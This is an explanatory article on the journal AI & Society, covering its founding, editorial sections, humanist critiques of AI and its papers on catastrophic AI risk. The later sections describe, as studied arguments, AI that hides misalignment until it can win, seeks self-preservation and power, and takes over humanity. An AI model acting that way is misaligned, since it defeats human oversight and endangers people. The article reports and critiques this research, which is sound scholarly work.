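# AI & Society: the Springer journal and its coverage of AI risk debates

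## What is AI & Society, and how did it begin?

*AI & Society* is a quarterly peer-reviewed journal, published by Springer, about artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on work, culture, politics and ethics. Karamjit S. Gill, now professor emeritus at the University of Brighton, founded it in the mid-1980s with a group of engineers, philosophers and AI researchers who wanted computers designed around human skill. He is still its editor-in-chief. The journal mostly publishes humanistic work, including criticism, ethics and studies of how people live and work with machines. But it has also published papers on whether AI could destroy humanity, some by leading researchers on that question, such as Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong.

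Those papers rely on a few terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of cognitive tasks humans can. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential, so a disaster that kills millions but allows recovery does not count.

Usage in the journal is looser than these definitions. The current statement of aims, as reproduced on Paperity's *AI & SOCIETY* page, links "existential risks" to biotechnology, nanotechnology and neuroscience without defining the phrase. The meaning of AGI is also unsettled. *Modern Prometheus*, a recent article in the journal, calls the path to AGI "ill-defined" and traces the idea back through "strong AI" and "human-level AI".

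### Cooley and human-centred systems

The founders used an older term from the factory, "human-centred systems", for machines and working methods that support human skill and judgement rather than replace them. The approach owes most to Mike Cooley, an engineer and trade unionist at Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft parts. In 1976 the company's shop stewards responded to the threat of job losses with the Lucas Plan, in which they proposed that the workforce switch to making socially useful products.

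In *Architect or Bee?*, a tribute to Cooley for the journal's thirtieth anniversary, Gill (2016) traces the journal's ethos to that plan and repeats the complaints behind it: technology could provide far more for society than it did, industry wasted the ingenuity of ordinary people, and it was a myth that computers and robots would automatically free them for creative work.

Cooley had made the case in a book, also called *Architect or Bee?*, first published in 1980. The title comes from Karl Marx, who wrote that even the worst architect differs from the best bee because the architect imagines the building before constructing it. Cooley and his allies were arguing against Taylorism, the management practice of breaking a job into measured steps and prescribing one best way to do each. In the journal's first volume, *Human centred systems* (Cooley, 1987) argued that methods from engineering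 and manufacturing often become the pattern for systems design in general, and that the loss of skill on the shop floor was therefore spreading to intellectual work, including design.

This view rests on the claim that much of what a skilled person knows is tacit, meaning that they can show it in practice but cannot fully state it as rules. Cooley warned that when engineers convert experience into data, judgement becomes calculation and the worker becomes an appendage of the machine. His alternative, which Gill calls human–machine symbiosis, combines the person's judgement with the machine's calculating power. *Digital cultural heritage standards* applies the idea to libraries, where curators hold scholarly knowledge handed down over generations. Under a human-centred design, software for digitising a collection would extend that knowledge without replacing the curator.

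The label "human-centred AI" now covers much more than Cooley's version, which was more political because it began with the question of who keeps the skilled work. *We're only human after all* counts 1,657 results for the term in the Scopus database, most of them since 2019, and at least 27 universities with a centre or institute promoting it. IBM, Google, Microsoft and the European Union's AI policymakers have also adopted the label.

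### From Brighton to the first issue

Gill came to the subject through education and the arts. Gill's *Transformative engagement* (2016) starts the story in 1981 with a Brighton project that built interactive tools for children with learning difficulties. At a University of Sussex summer school that year, he discovered Cooley's book. The project led to a research centre, which in 1983 held a conference called Artificial Intelligence for Society, chaired by the philosopher Michael Dummett. Participants there first discussed a humanistic forum on AI, as an alternative to research that treated thinking as computation.

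Gill spent a sabbatical year in 1985–86 at the Greater London Enterprise Board, an industrial development agency of the city's Labour administration. Cooley ran its technology division and had set up Technology Networks that joined universities, trade unions and community groups. He introduced Gill to researchers from across Europe and sponsored a research visit to the United States.

On that visit Gill met Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) against handing human judgement to machines. Weizenbaum introduced him to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research and among its most confident advocates. The plan for a journal, then called *Knowledge and Society*, took shape during a seminar that Gill held at the MIT Media Lab and Bob Lawler organised. Weizenbaum and Minsky disagreed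 sharply about what machines should do, but both supported basing the journal in Europe.

Springer was the only publisher to respond well to the proposal. Jamie Cameron had just moved there from Wiley, which had published Gill's book of the 1983 conference, and he wanted to open Springer's London office with a new journal. Cameron suggested the title *AI & Society*. In *Transformative engagement*, Gill also describes the name as a reply to exaggerated claims for AI and to politicians who held that there was no such thing as society. Margaret Thatcher's famous version of that remark appeared in print only in the autumn of 1987, so this is better read as a later interpretation than as the origin of the name.

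Sources differ on whether *AI & Society* began in 1986 or 1987. Gill dates the launch to July 1986, with a North American launch in 1987 at a Seattle meeting of computer professionals concerned with social responsibility. Cooley (1989), in *Human-centred Systems*, cites volume 1, number 1, as July 1987. The two dates are consistent if the agreement with Springer was made in 1986 and the first issue was printed in 1987. The journal's own description from about 2024 gives 1987 as the year it was established, while the current one gives 1986.

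Accounts of the early subtitle conflict. Gill's tribute to Cooley says the journal began as a "journal of human-centred systems" and turned to machine intelligence later, whereas *Transformative engagement* places machine intelligence in the 1980s and human-centred systems in the 1990s. Cooley's 1989 citation gives "The Journal of Human and Machine Intelligence". TU Dresden's library record for *AI & society* combines both themes from 1987, as "the journal of human-centred systems and machine intelligence". This is the most likely wording, because it would explain why the founders later remembered different parts of it. The present subtitle is *Knowledge, Culture and Communication*.

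The first issue already had the sceptical tone that the journal has kept. According to Digital Humanities Now's *Good AI Computing Well* (2018), Ajit Narayanan, a computer scientist who had attended the 1983 conference, described two directions in AI. In the first, which he called "Implement and be damned", programmers copied human experts' tasks for efficiency, and the result sometimes counted as AI only because they had written it in a language such as Lisp. He associated the second, "We're working on it", with grandiose claims.

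During the 1990s, European Union programmes linked the journal's editors with researchers in Japan and then in India, and several of those researchers joined its boards.

### Sections and review

Gill is still editor-in-chief nearly forty years later. AI & Society's *Guidelines for Special Issue Proposals* name him in that role and direct proposals to him, and he was still writing editorials in 2025, according to the journal's contents list on dblp, a computer science bibliography. Special issues may come from conferences, come from board members and their networks, or be commissioned by the editors, so the journal's coverage depends partly on whom its editors know.

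The journal now has four parts.

| Section | What it is for | Usual length | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Theoretically grounded and empirically strong work that adds significantly to knowledge | 10,000 words | Peer review |
| Open Forum | Arguments about the social impact of technology, including controversial themes | 8,000 words | Peer review |
| Reviews | Surveys of a literature or debate; book reviews | 8,000 words; book reviews 1,000–1,500 | Editorial Board for book reviews |
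| Curmudgeon Corner | Short, opinionated letters to the editor | 1,000–1,500 words | Editorial Board |

Open Forum dates from the journal's first years. Its papers are refereed, as the earlier description of AI & Society from about 2024 states, but to a different standard from research articles. Authors must engage closely with existing scholarship and argue a strong central message, but they need not report new findings. An Open Forum paper is therefore a refereed argument, which carries more weight than an opinion column but possibly less than a study. Seth Baum's papers on the factions in the AI debate appeared there.

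AI & Society invites papers that take an "over the horizon" view or challenge existing orthodoxies, according to its *Notes for Reviewers*. Referees fill in a form on which they judge, among other things, whether the paper surveys current research, argues coherently, and applies its method in a practical setting. They can accept a paper, accept it with minor changes, return it for major revision or reject it, and they choose whether to sign their report. No question on the form deals specifically with checking mathematics or data, so readers of the journal's few formal papers on AI risk should check the models independently.

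Curmudgeon Corner is much newer. Gill (2016) announced it in a February editorial, *Artificial super intelligence*, along with a Student Forum, which is not on the current list of sections. He introduced the column with several questions, including whether people can trust machine learning without understanding its inner workings, and what it is to be human in the age of the AI machine.

AI & Society's *Guidelines for contributors to the Curmudgeon Corner* call for a passionate and well-informed critique in an informal style, with no abstract, a target length of 1,000 words and a maximum of 2,000. The current aims also limit pieces to three references and two authors, and recommend a "slightly combative or contrarian edge". Members of the Editorial Board read the pieces, without outside referees.

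In an early example, *Artificial stupidity* (Ennals 2016) attacked the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, in two pages with one reference. Richard Ennals belonged to the journal's founding editorial team and had written a book against the plan in the 1980s. Drawing on a history by Richard Rhodes, he argued that Reagan was the only person at the 1986 summits who believed the shield would work, and that the plan still wrecked the talks on arms reduction. He then asked why the sceptics had kept quiet, and whether people today are any better at resisting "preposterous claims by snake oil salesmen".

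Part of his evidence is personal. He recalls that his publisher pulped the first edition of his book, and that someone on Vauxhall Bridge in 1985 asked him to "talk to my friends" because British ministers could not work through the usual channels. A referee for a research article would presumably have wanted documents for both stories, but the column relies on his testimony alone.

Xin Wei Sha and Marcus Foth now run the Curmudgeon Corner column. Queensland University of Technology's announcement, *Marcus Foth Appointed Associate Editor of AI & Society*, describes Foth's role as working alongside Sha on the column and encourages submissions from a wider range of people, particularly women scholars. Foth had already written for the journal and co-edited its 2023 special issue on AI in cities.

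The journal seems to have plenty of short pieces to publish. The first issue of 2025 includes seven consecutive items of two or three pages each, on subjects from religious robots to the theory that bots now produce most of the internet. Dblp does not list their section, but their length fits the column.

### Growth, and the neighbouring journals

AI & Society was a small journal for most of its history. Journal Metrics' *Journal decision profile* (2026), which draws on the open database OpenAlex, counts 59 items in 2016 and an average of about 121 a year from 2016 to 2021. Output reached 282 in 2022, fell to 205 in 2023, then rose to 333 in 2024 and 647 in 2025. The steepest growth came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, while AI research was expanding nearly everywhere.

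Not all of these items are research. OpenAlex lists 1,022 for 2021 to 2024 and classifies about 75% as articles and almost 18% as editorials. That is about 180 editorials in four years, far more than a quarterly needs to introduce its issues, so the category probably includes many Curmudgeon pieces.

Citations have risen too, although the measures differ. The impact factor is the average number of citations in one year to papers the journal published in the previous two years. It was 3.0 for 2022 and 2.9 for 2023. Journal Metrics calculates a similar two-year average from OpenAlex data, which was 4.4 in its August 2026 release. The two measures use databases that count different things, so the difference between 2.9 and 4.4 doesn't show growth. CiteScore, which tends to be higher because Scopus calculates it over four years, was 10.9 for 2025, up from 9.8 in the previous edition, as listed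 on the Chinese academic services site ais.cn.

These are averages, so a few heavily cited papers can raise them. They don't show whether a particular article is sound, whether people cited it in agreement, or which section it came from. The subject rankings are even rougher. Journal Metrics ranks *AI & Society* 147th among 1,171 neuroscience journals, though it hardly covers neuroscience. The site also warns that fast-growing journals can change in scope and editorial standards. It is hard for outsiders to judge how selective the journal is, because neither it nor Springer publishes an acceptance rate. The median time from submission to acceptance, 196 days, is based on only 35 papers.

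Springer also publishes the three journals closest to *AI & Society*. *Minds and Machines*, which began in 1991, covers the philosophy of mind, computation and cognitive science. *Ethics and Information Technology*, which began in 1999, mainly covers moral philosophy applied to computing. Both publish dozens of papers a year, so *AI & Society* is now several times the size of either. *AI and Ethics*, which began in 2021, focuses on the ethics and governance of AI. It is the closest in volume, with 2.1 million downloads in 2025, compared with about 1.55 million for *AI & Society* in 2023. *AI & Society* is the oldest of the four and the least limited by discipline. The 2016 issue in which Gill announced Curmudgeon Corner included a game-theoretic model of an AI arms race, a study of Turing tests and an essay on the architecture of ancient Persia.

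## What have its editors and humanist critics argued about AI?

Much of the criticism in *AI & Society* rests on one argument. Skilled people judge well because they draw on tacit knowledge, their bodies and shared practices. A computer works only on what someone has turned into symbols, rules or data, and those mean something only because people interpret them. An organisation that hands a judgement to a machine therefore loses whatever nobody managed to formalise, perhaps without noticing.

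The journal's writers describe a move "from judgment to calculation", a phrase taken from the subtitle of Weizenbaum's 1976 book. Gill (2019), in *From judgment to calculation*, names concern about this move as one of the journal's central driving forces. AI progress has refuted many of the critics' claims about what machines can do, but new abilities are much weaker evidence against their claims about meaning and experience.

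### Skill, the body and shared practice

In a 1987 paper in the first volume, Cooley argued that giving computers the routine parts of design would bring Taylorism into the design office. This division of work seemed to follow from the way engineers often described person and machine, as complementary opposites: the person slow, inconsistent and creative, the machine fast, consistent and "totally non-creative". Cooley objected that designers move back and forth between calculating and judging, and that nobody can say in advance where the creative step has to come.

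His main example was HARNESS, software that let architects arrange predetermined building elements on a screen. Architects at a British Computer Society meeting reported second-hand that colleagues who had used such systems for two or three years struggled to find ordinary design work because employers thought they had lost their skills.

Cooley wanted different machines. Normally, someone programs an automatic lathe by writing out each movement of the tool as a symbolic command. In the alternative he described, a skilled turner "machines" the part on a screen using a crank or joystick, and the computer derives the tool's movements from these actions. The program captures the turner's skill without anyone putting it into words. He also reported on a three-year, £3.8 million European project to build a whole human-centred manufacturing system.

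Twenty years later, Cooley generalized the argument in *From judgment to calculation* (2007). He argued that people call a process scientific only if it is predictable, repeatable and quantifiable, which rules out intuition and tacit knowledge from the start. He added that some users then become so dependent on the machine that they cannot question its results. The paper appeared in a birthday issue on the same theme, which also included Bo Göranzon's "Tacit knowledge and risks", according to a contents list circulated by the mailing list Humanist.

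Other contributors based the case on phenomenology, the study of experience as people live it. Most of them learned it from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley and a founding member of the journal's advisory board. In Dreyfus's account of skill, beginners follow explicit rules, but as they become experts they stop relying on the rules and respond to the whole situation. He took from Martin Heidegger the idea that people know the world first by dealing with it, and only later by describing it.

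Peter Brödner applied this to computing in *Coping with Descartes' Error*, part of the journal's 2019 issue in memory of Dreyfus and Weizenbaum. In Gill's summary, Brödner argues that AI researchers wrongly treat concepts as people's only access to the world and ignore the bodily know-how that comes first. He holds that all the intelligence in a computer is the programmer's, because the programmer gives it its functions. He thinks adding sensors and motors doesn't change this, because a robot moving through a room is still not a living body acting on its own account.

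Brödner's point about programmers fits the expert systems of the 1980s, which ran on hand-written rules, better than it fits language models. Developers set up a language model's training, but the model learns patterns that none of them wrote down. Brödner could answer that the intelligence then belongs to the people who wrote the training text, but that would be a new argument and would need its own defence.

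The critics also disagreed about what machines lack. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, argued for years with Dreyfus, who thought the missing thing was a body. Collins thought it was a place in society. He held that a person can join a social world by sharing its spoken language alone, and that fluent speech is itself a practice full of tacit knowledge. Language models have made the dispute more important. A model with no body cannot reach human understanding through text if Dreyfus was right. On Collins's view, the missing body matters less than whether the model takes part in a society or only processes its records.

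Massimo Negrotti, another founding editor, objected that Dreyfus had shown that experts stop consulting rules but had never explained what intuition is. It might be the brain applying absorbed rules very fast and unconsciously, in which case it gives no reason to think that machines can't match it.

Satinder Gill, who works on music and communication at Cambridge, takes Collins's position further in *Why thinking about the tacit is key for shaping our AI futures* (2023). She places tacit knowledge between people instead of inside each of them. She draws on Michael Polanyi, who coined the term and held that all knowing is personal and embodied, and on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that knowing what a word means is knowing how to use it with others.

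She is more critical of Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. In her reading, his account of how people understand one another relies on imagining oneself in the other person's place, which works best when the two are alike. She argues that people engage with real difference by moving and speaking in rhythm together, which she calls "tacit engagement". She also criticises interfaces that recognise only the gestures their designers listed beforehand. That criticism is weaker now that software can learn such categories from examples, but her broader claim, that data taken from individuals leaves out what happens between them, doesn't depend on it.

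Silva made the point about interpretation most directly in a 2016 paper on formal systems. In Gill's summary, a formal system does not contain its own interpretation, so people have to supply one and are responsible for it. Silva granted that a robot with sensors is better grounded in the world than a desktop computer. But a robot that cares for an old person would also have to share in the life of a group, which Silva considered out of reach "for now".

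### Gill's 2016 editorial on superintelligence

Gill's editorial *Artificial super intelligence* introduced Silva's paper and announced Curmudgeon Corner. It is his fullest response to the idea that AI could end humanity, and he accepts more of that idea than the journal's humanism might suggest. He says that AGI, like synthetic biology and geo-engineering, could bring very large benefits and also pose existential risks. He wants regulation in place even if no breakthrough looks imminent, because nobody can predict progress.

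Gill reports Bostrom's view that self-improving AI could enslave or destroy humanity, and his claim that a machine given human-friendly values would keep them however powerful it became. He cites Seth Baum and Bruce Tonn's point that catastrophic threats are not merely academic, and Baum's advice to reduce them through actions that appeal to what people already care about. But he calls the idea that humanity lives in a computer simulation "a computational fancy".

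In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2015, Edward Geist described a version of AI risk that fits *AI & Society* better than the superintelligence scenario, which he doubted. He thought AI could still be extremely dangerous by "amplifying human stupidity". It could make existing technologies faster, cheaper and deadlier, and so upset the strategic balances that keep societies safe, even if no machine had goals of its own. Geist added that machines able to carry out elaborate plans without self-awareness could be more dangerous than mechanical copies of human minds.

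Gill's own answer is human–machine symbiosis, which he illustrates with flying. Jet pilots had to learn which tasks to leave to the automatic systems and which to keep, and the helmet of the F-35 fighter lets its pilot "see through" the aircraft. The helmet extends a skill the pilot already has, much as Cooley wanted technology to do. Dividing tasks between pilot and autopilot is closer to the split that Cooley criticised in 1987, but Gill does not discuss this difference between his two examples.

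Gill ends a long list of questions by asking what it is to be human. He does so because developers who want to build AI that benefits society have to know how it should behave, and that depends on how people should behave, which nobody has settled. Researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals that people intend, face the same difficulty. Gill states it well, but he doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is or provide a way to tell a good answer from a bad one.

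### The editorials after ChatGPT

Gill (2024) writes in *Machine theology or artificial sainthood!* that the journal's concern in the 1980s was that judgement would become calculation, and that in the 2020s it is that the whole human being, "outer-inner", will become data. Cooley was defending turners, draughtsmen and architects, while Gill is now defending anyone who uses a social media platform.

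The explanation of the harm has changed too. Cooley blamed employers' drive to control work. *Seeing beyond the lens of Platonic Embodiment* (Gill, 2023) describes generative AI as a Faustian bargain in which people give up their souls for services that delight them. Gill also criticises the industry, borrowing the columnist John Naughton's complaint that its engineers are mesmerised by a technology they think might be an existential threat, while they ask governments to regulate it.

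An earlier editorial from 2024, *Eliza! A reckoning with Cartesian magic*, discusses ELIZA, the program Weizenbaum wrote to imitate a psychotherapist's questions. He meant it to make people more aware of the limits of computers, but to his surprise, some psychoanalysts welcomed it as a way to treat several hundred patients an hour. He concluded that people credit new technology with more intelligence than it has. Gill repeats the lesson he draws from Weizenbaum, that humans and computers belong to "separate and incommensurable realms". Outside the journal, *The Limits of Computation* also uses ELIZA to make sense of ChatGPT.

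The comparison is limited because ELIZA had almost no ability behind its replies, so explaining the trick was enough to dispel the illusion. Current chatbots do a great deal of useful work, so a critic has to say what they still lack. Gill relies here on the computer scientist Mihai Nadin, who argues that a program can win at chess but misses the most important thing, which is creating the game.

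The later editorials are also vaguer about what to do. Cooley described a joystick, a display and a budget, while Gill suggests ideas that a designer could not build much from, such as "Shiva's Dance of harmony" and the philosopher Martin Buber's distinction between treating others as things and meeting them as persons. *A tribute to Richard Ennals* (2025) is closer to the older style. It describes Ennals's view that AI has moved from exploration to exploitation, and that people often discover what does not work only when they apply it, so they have to watch the details of each application.

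### Four views of doomsday

The journal's editors and contributors disagree on how worried to be about AI. *Artificial thinking and doomsday projections* (White, Brandt and colleagues, 2023) contains an exchange between four scholars associated with the journal.

Jeffrey White, a philosopher who edits the Student Forum, is the most anxious. He starts with industry's control of the field, noting that private companies build most of the leading systems and hire about two-thirds of new AI PhDs in North America. He then discusses two warnings about extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky fears self-aware systems with values that differ from ours, and distrusts plans to let AI solve its own alignment. Dan Hendrycks argues that competition will lead AI to preserve itself. White imagines a civilisation that has run on autopilot for generations, with one AI checking another, and asks how anyone would know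 if the system had started to "hallucinate", or make things up. He doubts that a pause or regulation would guarantee a good outcome, and asks whom the rules would benefit.

Dietrich Brandt, a physicist who spent his career on human–machine systems at Aachen, worries more about financial markets than about rogue machines. Trading software already acts within microseconds, too fast for anyone to apply an ethical code, and he fears that a tiny fluctuation could set off a crisis in markets that behave chaotically. He has little faith in corporate ethics statements, which he compares to a magic mantra. He also writes that ChatGPT "seems to be ashamed" when it cannot answer, the kind of impression Weizenbaum warned about.

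Brandt is the only one of the four to propose an institution, an International AI Safety Foundation. He models it on the Flight Safety Foundation and the aviation safety branch of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and he stresses training and continuous supervision for everyone involved. The Flight Safety Foundation is an independent non-profit, whereas the FAA can ground aircraft, and Brandt does not say which powers his foundation would have. He points out that aviation became safe by learning from crashes. That method fails for any accident from which humanity could not recover.

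Larry Stapleton, an Irish specialist in information systems and one of the journal's editors, calls himself an "AI centrist". Asked whether the alarm about AI is much ado about nothing, he answers both "probably not" and "probably is". He expects that machines will never have feelings as people understand them, but will free people for work that needs feeling. At one bank, he says, automation gave staff more time for bereaved families. He trusts European regulation partly because software companies want it out of self-interest, since citizens won't adopt technology they distrust and clear rules protect developers from lawsuits.

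He is optimistic without rejecting the journal's older ideas. Stapleton, Smith and Murphy (2004), in *Systems engineering methodologies, tacit knowledge and communities of practice*, had already objected to engineers who treat knowledge as information. However, his evidence about risk is thin. The bank example is a single anecdote. He also says that society has a long record of handling even existential threats, but only a society that had survived such threats could report that record.

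Jan Söffner, a cultural theorist, makes the most original contribution. He begins by defending language models against the linguist Noam Chomsky's complaints about AI, which Stapleton had passed on. Söffner argues that if people are born with a universal grammar, as Chomsky taught, the older rule-based AI should have produced the best translators and chatbots, but it did not.

Söffner then supposes that a model could fully reproduce human linguistic routines. Such a model would do, without being conscious, what people do consciously. He calls this "not-not-thinking", because it isn't thinking without the experience of thinking, but "not thinking" would also be wrong. He believes that models fall short even of this, because people rely on feel when they speak. They start a sentence without knowing how it will end, and stutter when something feels wrong. He argues that this feel is why people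 can learn to speak sensibly from so much less data than a model needs.

For Söffner, the main danger is that people will mistake not-not-thinking for thinking. He finds the mistake in four familiar terms:

- **Bias.** Engineers who try to remove every bias assume that an objective view of human life exists, and so hide their own values behind it.
- **Hallucination.** A model's inventions reflect only its texts, whereas human fiction explores human existence.
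- **Alignment.** People usually adapt to new machines more than machines adapt to them, so alignment runs both ways and has no real aim.
- **Automation.** As machines take over skilled activities, people behave more like machines.

The data argument is the most testable. It shows that people and models learn differently, but a less efficient learner can still end up more capable. His point about alignment is stronger because it holds however well the models perform.

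### Testing the claims against current AI

Contributors to the journal made many predictions about AI performance, and a good number have failed. Nadin conceded in the 2019 issue that Dreyfus had asserted speech recognition was impossible. Gill's 2016 editorial repeated a journalist's claim that artificial neural networks could not match the brain's speed or accuracy. It also summarised Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah's study of Turing tests, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Warwick and Shah concluded that machines had a long way to go before they could hold human-like conversations for long periods, which chatbots now do every day.

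Cooley's claim that the machine is "totally non-creative" no longer holds either, at least if creativity means producing something new and valuable. In March 2016, a month after Gill's editorial, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that commentators first suspected a mistake, but professional players came to admire it as creative. Nadin's test is harder to apply, since a program can invent a game but he would presumably say that it has no reason to play.

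A single mistake is poor evidence of a permanent limit. Gahrn-Andersen (2025), in *Beyond symbol processing*, starts from an example by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who asked an earlier version of ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. The model failed to answer "Laura". Floridi took this as a sign of "agency without intelligence", meaning that models process text statistically without understanding it. But he also noted that they learn to avoid most such errors once people find them. Gahrn-Andersen attributes the gap between AI and human cognition to embodiment, so a better answer to a riddle would not close it.

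AI no longer has to lack a body, either. Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies* describes early attempts to let a robot serve as a language model's "hands and eyes". If embodiment means sensors and movement, engineers can supply it. Brödner had already answered that it means a living body, for which things matter. That definition protects his argument from the robot examples, but it also rules out any robot's performance as evidence against him.

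Scholars disagree about whether performance should count as evidence of understanding. In *Large Language Models*, Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) point out that nobody observes understanding directly, even in other people. We attribute it to them because doing so helps us predict what they will do. On this view, we could also attribute understanding to a machine if that were the easiest way to predict its behavior. Söffner and Brödner would reject this even for better models, because they hold that understanding involves experience, which prediction leaves out.

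The journal's claims about people are easier to test, and they don't depend on machines performing poorly. A doctor can lose the habit of questioning a diagnostic system that is usually right, and an architect can lose skills to software that designs well. Better systems make both more likely, because users have less reason to check the results. In 1987 Cooley called for research into whether deskilling was inherent in how firms introduced computer-aided design or resulted only from misuse. The same question now applies to programmers who supervise AI agents instead of writing code, and answering it would require measuring what they can still do unaided.

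## What arguments has it published for and against catastrophic risk from AI?

The journal's writers on catastrophic risk, many of them analytic philosophers, accept that machines may come to outperform people. They ask how developers would behave before that happens and what goals the machines would have, which are different questions from those raised in the journal's humanist criticism.

### A race between developers

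In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used game theory to model a race to build the first powerful AI. They released the paper in 2013 as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

In the model, n teams compete to build an AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can win by taking fewer precautions when µ is small.

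A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper then solves for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, so all teams choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, compared with letting a rival win, is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, its AI is slightly more dangerous, so the expected loss is ε/n. Gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, no team gains by cutting safety, and every team chooses s = 1.

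With private information, each team knows only its own capability, c, and sets its safety level at s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With public information, each team knows every team's capability, and only the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, matters. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can win by cutting its own to just below s − Δ, or it can lose and get a payoff of s(1 − e). It prefers to lose once s falls to Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or 1 if Δ is larger than e.

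Averaging over the possible capabilities gives the total risk of disaster:

- **No information:** 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en, and otherwise 0.
- **Private information:** 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ < en − e + 1, and otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ].
- **Public information:** 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ < e. If µ is larger, add (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] to this.

For µ = 1, the formulas give these risks:

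| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Lower enmity reduces the risk, and having fewer teams usually does too. But with private information, e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five, because only weak teams take risks and the winner among five is rarely weak. Surprisingly, the risk is always lowest when teams have no information.

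The case of two teams at e = 1 shows why. Uninformed teams both choose s = 1/2. Once each team knows its own capability, it chooses s = c/2, so even the most capable possible team is no more careful than before, and every other team is less careful. Cutting safety harms a weak team only if it wins, which it seldom does, so it has little reason not to cut. Its cuts also bring the teams' scores closer together, which gives strong teams more to gain from cutting safety. With public information, the leader can be only as careful as its margin allows, and with two teams the margin averages a third.

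This result assumes that precautions always slow a team down, that only the winner's safety matters, that teams cannot make binding agreements, and that everyone agrees on how dangerous a given safety level is. The last assumption matters because a team that underestimated the danger would cut corners even without a rival. In the private-information case with two teams and µ = 1, the risk approaches one third as enmity approaches zero, even though teams with no enmity would have no reason to cut corners. The model's numbers are therefore a poor guide to actual risk, and the model is more useful for showing whether each factor raises or lowers it.

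Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, merging teams and favouring research in which recklessness brings little advantage. They were more cautious about secrecy because it can undermine the trust that agreements need. In 2013 they thought real developers were close to the no-information case, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which route would work. Leading companies now publish test scores and sell their models, so their situation is much closer to the public-information case.

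### Dung's argument for disempowerment

The race model assumes that careless development could end in disaster. Dung (2025), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, tries to show why it would. He concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, most likely through extinction. He defines disempowerment as people losing the ability to determine their own future, much as the future of chimpanzees now depends on humans.

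His first premise is that humanity will be able to build AI that would succeed at this if it tried. He doesn't think this takes superintelligence. AI that beat people at research, hacking or persuasion might be enough, because it would also think faster, never tire and be easy to copy. He bases his timing on how language models have improved as developers made them larger. He cites the researcher Ajeya Cotra's projection that the computing power available for training will grow by about ten orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2100.

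The second premise is that if people can build such AI, they will. Companies and armed forces have strong reasons to build it, and more groups will be able to as algorithms spread and computing gets cheaper. Dung rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons, which need large projects that inspectors can monitor, add little to economic growth and are obviously dangerous.

Third, some of this AI will be misaligned. Developers have to specify complicated human goals and ensure the system follows them in unfamiliar situations. They usually find misalignment by trial and error, but a system able to take over would have reason to behave well until it could win, so every developer would have to get this right on the first attempt.

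The fourth premise is that misaligned AI of this kind will try to take over, because power and self-preservation help with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. People, for example, reduced the number of gorillas without setting out to, because they wanted the land. Dung's fifth premise, that an AI which can succeed and does try will succeed by 2100, is nearly true by definition.

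The argument is logically valid, so its conclusion is at least as probable as all the premises being true together. Dung leaves readers to assign the probabilities. A reader who gives each of the four main premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets a minimum of 41% for the conclusion. At 50% each, the minimum is 6%.

In response to a link to Dung's paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that nobody has reason to believe we know how to build machines that surpass people at planning and reasoning. This objection is much weaker now that language models have taken on long technical tasks with little help. The second premise has also held up. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but the leading developers continued training them.

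A better objection is that Dung's premises are in tension. He expects many groups to have such AI, which makes it likely that at least one system will be misaligned. But if dozens of companies and governments have comparable systems, a rogue one has to defeat the others as well as the humans, so it may not be "capable" in his strong sense. He replies that relying on friendly AI for protection requires several optimistic assumptions, including a responsible first developer. That is fair, but his argument requires the rogue system to win, and he doesn't show that it would. Outside the journal, Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to gain extreme power, and that the case for expecting this is still speculative.

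### Could a narrow AI become a general agent?

Some researchers worry that a specialised AI could improve itself until it starts to act on the world at large. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (Jebari and Lundborg 2020), published in Open Forum in *AI & Society*, argues that this cannot happen.

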